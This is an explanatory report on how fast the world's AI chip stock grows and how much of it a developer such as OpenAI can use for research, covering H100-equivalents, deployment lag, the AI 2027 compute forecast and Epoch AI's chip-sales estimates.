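# How fast AI chip production is growing, and how much of it one AI developer can use

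## The three numbers behind a developer's research computing power

AI developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google use very large numbers of specialized processors. They use part of this computing power to run finished models for customers and the rest for research, which here includes both trial runs and the training of new models. A developer's research computing power depends on how much computing power exists in the world, what share of it the developer can use, and what fraction of that share it keeps for research. Developers rarely disclose these figures, and much of the public evidence comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends.

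People who forecast AI progress need to estimate a developer's research computing power. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given ability, such as doing the work of a developer's own research staff, and a takeoff model estimates how fast AI goes on improving from there. Researchers test a new method by training models with it, so a developer's chips limit how many ideas it can try and how large a model it can train afterwards. Demand for chips grows once AI systems do some of the research, because the developer then has to run those systems as well as their experiments. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, budgets for each of these uses separately. If a timeline or takeoff model starts with too high a figure for research computing power, or assumes that it grows too fast, its forecast will be wrong as well.

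### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. This work consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another's results, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is far faster at it than an ordinary computer's processor. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

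Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because chips differ so much. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s, a heavily downgraded chip for the Chinese market, and about 201,000 B200s, its newest model at the time. The B200s had ten times the combined computing power of the H20s.

Forecasters therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in AI work in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, and to multiply the result by the number of chips. Eight bits is a coarse format for storing numbers, but AI tolerates it well, and the leading developers now use it widely both for training and for inference (running a trained model). Some of the resulting ratios:

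| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200, B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

Total sales to the end of 2025 also come to about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This matches the number of chips only because the weak and strong chips happened to average about one H100 each.

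Dean uses a slightly different unit, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives about 15,800, the score Dean starts from. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's operations per second, so the two units mostly agree.

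Both figures come from a specification sheet, and real performance also depends on factors such as memory speed. Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. A forecast in H100e may therefore understate how fast developers' ability to run AI researchers grows, even if it is right about the chips.

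### Shipments, stock and deployment lag

Shipments are the computing power that chip sellers deliver in a period. The stock is all the computing power in existence at a date. It is easy to mistake a growth rate for one of them for a growth rate for the other, and they can differ a good deal. Each year's shipments add to the stock, so the stock's growth factor for a year is 1 + (shipments in the year ÷ stock at the start of it). Take an invented world that starts with 1 million H100e, where shipments double every year until year 4 and then level off:

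| Year | Shipments (million H100e) | Growth of shipments | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | 5 | 5× |
| 2 | 8 | 2× | 13 | 2.6× |
| 3 | 16 | 2× | 29 | 2.2× |
| 4 | 32 | 2× | 61 | 2.1× |
| 5 | 32 | 1× | 93 | 1.5× |

The stock grows faster than shipments at first because it starts from a small base, and its growth rate falls only gradually to theirs. Even in year 5, when shipments do not grow, the stock grows by half.

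The real market has resembled the upper rows of the table. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It also estimates that in 2025 the total stock of computing power tripled, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7 times. If shipments keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's annual growth should gradually fall from 3 times towards 2.5 times, even if nothing goes wrong with chip supply.

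Strictly, the stock should exclude chips that have failed or that their owners have switched off. Epoch AI does not subtract them, although it thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years. The omission hardly matters while growth is this fast, because the 2022 sales that Epoch AI lists total only about 280,000 H100e, under 2% of all sales by the end of 2025. Retirements would matter more if shipments levelled off.

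A bigger correction is for chips that have been sold but are not yet in use. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers. The finished server must then be shipped to a data center and installed. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use. There is little hard evidence on how long it is. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

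Because the stock is growing so fast, even a short lag between delivery and use makes the working stock much smaller than the total sold. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, sellers had delivered about 16 million at least three months earlier, so that was the working stock if the lag was one quarter. If the lag was two quarters, the working stock was only the 12 million or so delivered at least six months earlier.

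Using one lag for every chip is also a simplification. Epoch AI imagines an extreme case in which two thirds of all chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go straight into service. With a stock that has tripled to 20 million H100e in a year, about 11 million would be running, compared with under 7 million if every chip had a one-year lag.

### Owning chips and using them

Most of the leading developers do not own the chips they use. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. They rent from companies like Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This may change, because both were reportedly interested in owning some of their computing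 power, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but much of this served customers of its cloud business, including Anthropic, or products such as search and advertising. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million by Epoch AI's median estimate. Meta owned about 2.3 million and needed many of them to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, which left about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI owned almost no chips but used about 1.74 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. There is no good evidence that DeepMind was far ahead, although ranking developers by what their parent companies own would put it there.

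A research forecast needs the usage share, which is the part of the world's working stock of chips that one developer has available, whether it owns the chips or rents them. A rented chip still counts when it is idle. Some cases are debatable, such as the servers Microsoft owns and uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI leaves those servers out of OpenAI's total, which seems right for a research forecast because OpenAI did not pay for them and probably could not have used them for research.

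A developer's usage share can also change without any change in ownership. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 280,000 H100e that belongs to SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI. The deal raised Anthropic's usage share and lowered xAI's, although the world stock didn't grow and no chips changed owner.

### The identity, worked for OpenAI

The three numbers combine in a simple product:

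research compute = working stock × usage share × research fraction

The research fraction is the part of a developer's computing power that goes to research and training rather than to serving customers. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, all three terms have at least a rough estimate. The working stock was about 16 million H100e, if chips took one quarter to install. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, a figure that Epoch AI derives mainly from what OpenAI has disclosed about the electrical capacity of its data centers, and this makes a usage share of about 11%. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research. Hence:

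16 million × 0.109 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87 million H100e

Repeating the sum with other lags changes two of the terms and leaves the answer alone:

| Deployment lag | Working stock (million H100e) | OpenAI's usage share | Research fraction | Research compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8.7% | 50% | 0.87 |
| One quarter | 16 | 10.9% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Two quarters | 12 | 14.5% | 50% | 0.87 |

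The amount stays put because nobody obtained it from the world stock in the first place. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips directly, and the share is just that estimate divided by whatever one takes the working stock to be. (The lag does have a small effect on the estimate itself, since it changes how many of OpenAI's chips are likely to be of the newest type.)

A forecaster projects the stock of chips and the developer's share of it, then multiplies the two, and both projections must assume the same lag. Applying the 14.5% in the bottom row to all 20 million H100e sold would give OpenAI 1.45 million for research, which is two thirds too high. For Google DeepMind, the lag affects even the present estimate, because Epoch AI starts from the chips Google has bought and has to work out how many are running.

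The 0.87 million figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so with a research fraction of one half, the research share could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1 million. The fraction is also uncertain, because it comes from reports of how OpenAI divided its spending over the whole year, which may not match how it divided its chips in December. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

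### How the growth rates combine

Research compute is the product of three numbers, so its yearly growth factor is found by multiplying theirs. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's usage share by a factor of 1.5. The company's computing power would then grow about 3.4 times a year, but its research compute would grow at the same rate only if the research fraction stayed constant. If that fraction fell from 60% to 50% in a year because the company needed more chips for its customers, research compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 × 0.83, or about 2.8.

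OpenAI's growth in 2025 can be broken down in the same way. Its total computing power went from about 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million, a factor of 4.5, while the world stock roughly tripled. This implies that its usage share grew by a factor of about 1.5, as in Dean's forecast. But the starting figure is uncertain, which weakens the match as evidence. Epoch AI's estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services goes from 506,000 to 1.64 million, a factor of only 3.2, which would mean the share barely rose. On either estimate, research compute probably grew more slowly than the total, because research took a larger part of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 than in 2025.

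The usage share and the research fraction also cannot exceed 100%. A usage share that started at 11% and grew by a factor of 1.5 each year would cover the entire world stock after about five and a half years. Over any longer period, a developer's research compute can grow only as fast as the stock does.

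## The AI 2027 compute forecast of April 2025

Romeo Dean, who specializes in forecasting AI chip production and use, wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Dean's forecast estimates how many chips such a company could have by then and how it would use them. It is the fullest published forecast to cover chip production, the developers' shares and their internal use of chips together.

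Dean estimates the world's stock of AI chips, then the leading developer's share of it, then how the developer divides its chips between uses. The scenario's training run for a model called Agent-1, which lasts from July 2025 to February 2026, shows how these steps fit together. Dean starts from a world stock of 18 million H100e, gives the leading developer 9% of it, and assigns 40% of the developer's chips to training, or about 650,000 H100e. Over seven or eight months at 30% of their peak speed, these chips would carry out about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which matches the size he gives for the run.

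### Production

Dean counts any processor that is at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. By this definition, the world had about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025, and he expected it to have 100 million by the end of 2027. He attributes the growth to chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories producing 1.65 times as many of them. Together, these multiply total compute by about 2.23 each year, which he rounds to 2.25.

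Efficiency here means computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia's processors have been getting bigger as well as faster, and a processor with twice the silicon takes up twice as much of a factory's output. Dean expected the leading chip of 2027, Nvidia's Rubin, to be six times as fast as the H100 but about 2.4 times the size. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient after three years, a gain of about 35% a year, which matches the historical trend he takes from Epoch AI. He assumed that other companies' chips would improve at the same pace, since they depend on the same advances at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the market.

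He therefore measures factory output in H100-sized chips and multiplies it by the efficiency of the average new chip:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (million H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year's end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

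For 2025, 9 million × 1.22 gives 11 million H100e. For 2027, 25 million × 2.4 gives 60 million, which added to the existing 40 million makes 100 million. In each year between 2023 and 2027, the stock grows by slightly less than that year's production. Dean assumes that a chip stays usable for about four years, so part of the gap may be due to retirements, and the rest is probably due to rounding.

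The table also shows that factories would make 60% of the 2027 stock in 2027 itself, the year that anyone writing in April 2025 knew least about. If production that year fell a quarter short of the forecast, the stock would reach only 85 million.

The early columns are estimates too. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and assumed that this was 60% of the market. For 2024, he estimated about 3 million from Nvidia and 2 million from everyone else. He checked that ratio against Nvidia's share of world spending on AI chips, which was about $100 billion of roughly $180 billion. His figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later count of about 20 million H100e sold by then.

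Dean forecasts that yearly spending on AI data centers will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, even though the cost of each H100e will fall from $40,000 to $15,000. In the forecast, the data centers' power needs rise from 9 to 62 gigawatts.

### Packaging and memory as the limits

To find the growth rate of 1.65, Dean looked at three things needed to make AI chips: wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC prints processors), advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The scarcest of these limits how fast chip production can grow.

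He rules out wafer supply as a limit on AI chip production. In 2023 TSMC produced about 2.5 million wafers on its two most advanced production lines, enough for 70 million chips at about 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer. AI took about 2 million of these, or 3%. His table gives 3 million for that year, or 4%, which leads to the same conclusion. Even the 25 million chips he expected in 2027 would need only 36% of the 2023 capacity, and TSMC was increasing that capacity by about 15% a year. According to some reports, these lines were also running at as little as 70% of capacity.

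Packaging had much less spare capacity, because AI chips already used most of TSMC's. High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack several memory chips precisely and connect them. One company, SK Hynix, supplied about 60% of it. Both industries had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC had announced packaging growth of only 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its memory would grow 1.6-fold.

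Dean expected both industries to beat these plans and double their capacity each year. He then divided this growth factor of 2 by 1.2 because the work was getting harder. Packaging was moving towards stacking chips in three dimensions, and memory stacks were going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16, so factories would have to change their production lines and would throw away more faulty parts. The result is 1.67, close to the 1.65 he uses.

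The two adjustments almost cancel, so Dean ends up close to the suppliers' own plans, but each has a large effect. Without the division by 1.2, the computing power produced would grow by a factor of 2 × 1.35 = 2.7 a year, and production in 2027 would be about 98 million H100e instead of 60 million. Dean gives reasons for some reduction, but no calculation that leads to 1.2.

He also expected wafer supply to become the limit on chip output after 2027, because AI chips would take up so much of TSMC's advanced production lines. Yearly growth in output would then fall from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times.

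### The leading developer's share

Dean used OpenAI as his example of a leading developer. Its reported costs implied that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024. Because its capacity was growing through the year, he guessed that it had 460,000 by December, about 5% of the world's stock. He expected the leading developer to have 15–20% by the end of 2027.

Dean uses announced spending to estimate how many chips each company will own. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of this, or $56 billion, would go on AI servers, enough to buy 2.4 million H100e at about $23,000 each. He forecasts that Microsoft, Google and Amazon will each own 18% of the world's stock by 2027. The leading developer would own about 6%, at a cost of $90 billion, and rent the rest of the chips it uses.

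His projection for the users of chips looks quite different:

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Google, advanced AI development | 6% | 16% |
| Meta, advanced AI development | 4% | 6% |
| China, advanced AI development | 2% | 12% |
| Other users in the US | 23% | 11% |
| Other users in the rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

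The remainder goes to other work at Google, Meta and the Chinese companies. (The 12% for xAI is probably an error, because Dean has xAI using only its own chips and elsewhere says that it will own 9%.) Together, the developers of advanced AI in the first six rows go from using under a quarter of the world's AI chips to using about three quarters.

Some of this comes from businesses and startups that rent chips from cloud companies, whose combined share falls from 41% to 22%. Dean argues that these businesses and startups have less to gain from rapid expansion than AI developers with yearly revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. He forecasts that the leading developer's revenue will grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. Microsoft and Amazon would then build data centers mainly to meet demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

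About as much comes from Google and Meta moving their own chips to AI development. Dean thought that in 2024 both companies used only about 30% of their chips to develop advanced AI. The rest, which mostly ran their recommendation systems, made up about 24% of the world's stock. He expected Google to use 90% of its chips for AI development by 2027 and Meta 80%, leaving only 3% or 4% of the world's stock for everything else the two companies do.

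No group in the table has to give up chips, because the total stock grows nearly twelvefold in the same three years. The cloud customers go from 41% of 8.5 million H100e, or 3.5 million, to 22% of 100 million, or 22 million. Even the other work at Google and Meta would have more computing power than before. This makes such a large shift in shares easier to believe, though the other users would still have to accept much slower growth than the developers.

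In the forecast, both the stock and the leading developer's share of it grow, so that developer's computing power grows about 3.4 times a year, from 460,000 to about 18 million H100e in three years. Dean calls the leading developer's share "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and says that the projection could describe any of the top one to three companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 11% of the working stock at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 9% that Dean uses for that winter.

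### How the developer divides its chips

Dean then divides the leading developer's computing power among six uses:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing power (million H100e) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Making synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
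| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Synthetic data is data that AI models generate for training other models. Monitoring means using a cheaper model to check the main models' inputs and outputs.

The research fraction of compute rises from 65% in 2024 to 83% at the end of 2027, if everything except serving customers and monitoring counts as research. For 2025 the table implies 68%, whereas Epoch AI puts OpenAI's actual figure at roughly half. Research compute grows about 77-fold over the period, from 160,000 to 12.5 million H100e, mostly because the developer's total compute grows 60-fold, and the rising research fraction adds fairly little.

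The changes within research are much larger. The compute used for experiments grows from about 10,000 H100e to more than 5 million, a factor of about 500. Dean expects this growth because AI systems take over more and more of the researchers' work in 2027, which makes the chips needed to test ideas the main constraint on progress.

Training takes a smaller share because the company doesn't start training a large new model in 2027. Developers usually train a model in two stages: pre-training on a huge body of text, and post-training, which teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. In the scenario, the company pre-trains a large model in 2026 and spends 2027 improving it. It doesn't spread the work over many more chips, partly because it worries that copying the model to more sites would make it easier to steal.

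The share of the company's compute that serves customers falls from 33% to 13% because the company delays releasing its best models, which are now more useful to it for research. Customers still get about 2 million H100e at the end of 2027, roughly 24 times as much as in 2024.

There is some evidence for the 2024 shares. Dean estimates that the chips serving OpenAI's customers could process about 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in February 2024 that the company generated 100 billion words a day. Dean can reach 2 trillion tokens from that figure by assuming rapid growth over the year and counting the models' input as well as their output. His check on training works less well. He describes 100,000 H100s spending four months on pre-training and another two and a half on post-training. This averages about 54,000 chips over the year, whereas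 a 40% share of OpenAI's computing power would be 100,000.

The figures for later years are projections. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts the number of leading AI models up to 2028, reuses most of Dean's training shares. But it considers his final split, 20% for training and 80% for everything else, an aggressive assumption about AI automation, and uses 30% and 70% instead.

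### Why running AI researchers stays at 6%

Dean forecasts that a company with superhuman AI researchers would use only 6% of its chips to run them. He argues that this already provides plenty of researchers, and that running more would take chips away from the experiments they need.

He estimates the number of researchers from the memory they would use. To write each token, a model has to read through its own parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its notes on the task so far. The size of a chip's memory therefore limits how many copies of the model can work at once, and the speed at which the chip reads its memory limits how fast they work. Dean imagines a specialized chip of 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it reads at 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes. He leaves 11 terabytes for the notes, at about 25 gigabytes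 per copy, so:

copies per chip = 11,000 ÷ 25 = 440

tokens per second for each copy = 720 ÷ (5 + 11) = 45

The company could also spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. Each copy would then write about 1,350 tokens a second, but 1,000 chips would run only 1,000 copies instead of 440,000. Dean assumes a compromise between the number of copies and their speed, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second at the end of the year. He describes the typical speed as around 20 times that of human thought.

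Dean estimates that the company had about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and assumes it had 1,000 employees, or 10 chips each. At the end of 2027, it would have 5.25 million H100e for experiments, or about 9 for each AI copy. That is nearly as many as each employee had, but the copies would think perhaps 20 times as fast, so they would have far less computing power to test each idea. If the company doubled the share of chips running AI researchers to 12% and took the extra chips from experiments, each copy would have fewer than 4 for experiments.

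This argument supports a low figure, though not 6% specifically, and it assumes that AI researchers need as many experiments as people do. Eli Lifland, another researcher at the AI Futures Project, points out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that a company with a vast supply of AI labor could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, which might justify using a larger share of its computing power to run AI researchers. The paper's model still uses a similar figure, defining an automated coder as an AI that can replace a company's human coders while using 5% of the company's computing power.

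### How much depends on the scenario

Dean labels his confidence in each part of the forecast. He calls his estimates of production and shares "uncertain but informed" and says they are relatively independent of the scenario. He calls the division of the developer's chips "a best guess not an informed forecast". That division, like his estimates of the number of AI researchers and the company's finances, depends far more on the rapid AI progress that the scenario assumes. He also labels the number of researchers "uncertain but informed", which seems generous because he calculates it from the 6%.

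Even the production figures depend slightly on the scenario. From past trends alone, Dean would have put the efficiency of the average chip in 2027 at 2.2 times the H100's, but he raised it to 2.4 because he expected AI to help design specialized chips. This assumption makes little difference to the forecast. At 2.2, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e and the final stock 95 million.

The leading developer's share depends more heavily on the scenario than the total chip stock does. The forecast share is possible only if revenue grows very fast. Dean also expects a lead in AI to compound, because the leading company can spend its revenue on more chips and use its better AI to do faster research. If AI progress were slower, the stock might still reach about 100 million H100e, with less of it going to one company.

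The forecast's division of chips in 2027 is the part that applies least well to other timelines. The share used for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in 2027 because, in the forecast, AI has automated research by then. Someone who expects that to happen in 2030 has no reason to use the 2027 columns for 2027, and would do better to start from the 2026 column.

### Revisions since April 2025

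The AI Futures Project has checked the forecast against events and has since lowered its expectations for later growth. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was "mostly on pace"; 7 of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which Dean's forecast relied on to pay for the chips, had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

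The possible exception was the largest training run. Agent-1 was supposed to use about four times as much computing power as the model before it and finish training by February 2026. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was very unsure of this because developers disclose so little about training. If the guess is right, the developers had the chips but used them for other things, so the error would be in Dean's third step, not his first two.

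*AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought the top American developers were within about two months of one another. So far this gives little support to the idea that one company's lead compounds.

The project had already changed how it used compute in its own forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) projected slower growth in the leading developer's computing power and staff than before, which delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman AI coder by about a year. Including experiment compute delayed it by another year. The earlier timelines model had treated researchers' labor as the only input to better software, even though Dean's forecast, published alongside it, projected that experiments would be the largest use of chips by the end of 2027.

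By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project was preparing a revised forecast of the world stock. Dean's spreadsheet, which runs beyond 2027, projects that the world's AI computing power will reach 435 gigawatts in 2030. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026), in the compute forecast for another scenario, *Europe 2031*, write that the project's forthcoming work has slower growth than Dean's spreadsheet. They adopt the slower growth, and expect the yearly growth rate to fall from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031. An earlier draft of their page gave the project's new figure for 2030 as 300 gigawatts, nearly a third below Dean's. The published version omits that figure but keeps an estimate of 373 gigawatts for 2031 that the draft had derived from it.

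Their main reason for the slowdown is a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. This fits Dean's original view that wafers would limit growth after 2027. Neither version of the page includes a new figure for the end of 2027 to compare with his 100 million H100e.

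## Epoch AI's count of chips sold

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so checking a production forecast like Dean's requires an outside estimate. The fullest public one is Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It estimates how many chips of each model these companies delivered each quarter and converts them into H100e. The estimates rest on good evidence for Nvidia but much less evidence for some of the other companies.

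### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing equipment, which was $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. This figure excludes the cables and switches that connect chips, because Nvidia reports those separately. Epoch AI deducts 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

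The B200 is a simple example. In the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. At about $37,000 per B200, that is roughly 300,000 chips. About two thirds of the fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so about 200,000 chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. At 2.5 H100e per chip, they add 500,000 H100e to the total.

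Epoch AI bases the split between chip models mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Prices are harder to find, because Nvidia has no public price list and large buyers get discounts. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip, such as $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300. If the true price were at the bottom of that range rather than near the middle, the same revenue would mean about 13% more chips.

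Nvidia has also given totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model's total is too low by about 0.9 million H100e, because it has 0.3 million too many Hoppers but 0.5 million too few Blackwells, and each Blackwell is worth two and a half Hoppers.

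The Hopper count agrees with Huang's partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to agree. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the organization fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected model then gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The Blackwell count, which is 15% too low, is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be.

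### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys the finished chips from the chip company Broadcom, which does the detailed engineering and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue, but this includes networking chips and chips for other customers. The 2025 version of the method, described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), attributes 65–70% of that revenue to custom AI processors, based on remarks by Broadcom's executives, and estimates Google's share from analysts' reports.

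The price of a TPU has to be estimated as well. You and colleagues add up what its parts cost and then add Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Epoch AI now assumes a margin between 50% and 65%. A chip that cost $4,000 to make would sell for $8,000 at a 50% margin and $11,400 at a 65% margin, so the higher margin implies 30% fewer chips for the same revenue. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing values at random from each input's range, and reports the median result with an interval around it.

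AMD's accounts combine its AI chips with ordinary server processors, but it disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. To get quarterly figures, You and colleagues spread this revenue over the year and estimate later quarters from AMD's comments on demand. For Huawei, they rely on other analysts, who disagree. Most estimates for 2025 were between 700,000 and 800,000 chips, but the US Commerce Department's was 200,000. The disagreement has little effect on the dataset's total computing power, because Huawei's chips account for under 4% of it.

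Epoch AI's count of Amazon's chips has been its least certain. Epoch AI originally started from two data centers built for Anthropic, which together held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It judged that these were about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million. Amazon later disclosed shipment figures, and in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million.

In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimates for Google after concluding that Google had switched to new TPU models faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%. If the assumed mix of old and new models is wrong, an estimate of computing power can be far off even when the chip count is nearly right.

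The cut to the Trainium2 estimate and the increase to the TPU estimate were each 0.7–0.8 million H100e, about 4% of the total sold by the end of 2025, so they nearly cancelled out. The world total is therefore more reliable than the figures for single makers or quarters, where Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The total is probably a little low, because the dataset leaves out smaller chip designers and the chips that Microsoft and Meta make for themselves.

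### Sales up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported total sales of over 15 million H100e when the dataset launched in January 2026. The chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average electricity use of New York City. At the time, Nvidia's accounts ran only to October 2025. After figures for the last months of the year were added, the total for the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

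For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's data give this breakdown by maker, with Amazon's figure adjusted for the later cut:

| Maker | Chips (thousands) | Computing power (million H100e) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032 | 2.37 | 64% |
| Google | 781 | 0.80 | 22% |
| AMD | 114 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Amazon | 290 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Huawei | 200 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Total | 2,417 | 3.70 | 100% |

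*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That was 65% more chips than in the quarter before, and twice the computing power. Broadcom had shipped nearly as many chips a year earlier (781,000), so almost all of the year's growth in computing power came from more powerful TPUs. The average TPU went from about 1 H100e to 2.5.

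Broadcom's accounts roughly support this estimate. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts the company's AI chip revenue for the quarter at $16.7 billion. If 65–70% of that was still for custom processors, and all of those were TPUs, the price was about $14,000 per chip, slightly above the $12,000–13,000 that Epoch AI has used for the TPU v7. But the assumption that they are all TPUs is getting weaker. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also began shipping a chip for OpenAI that quarter, so Epoch AI will have to divide the revenue between more customers.

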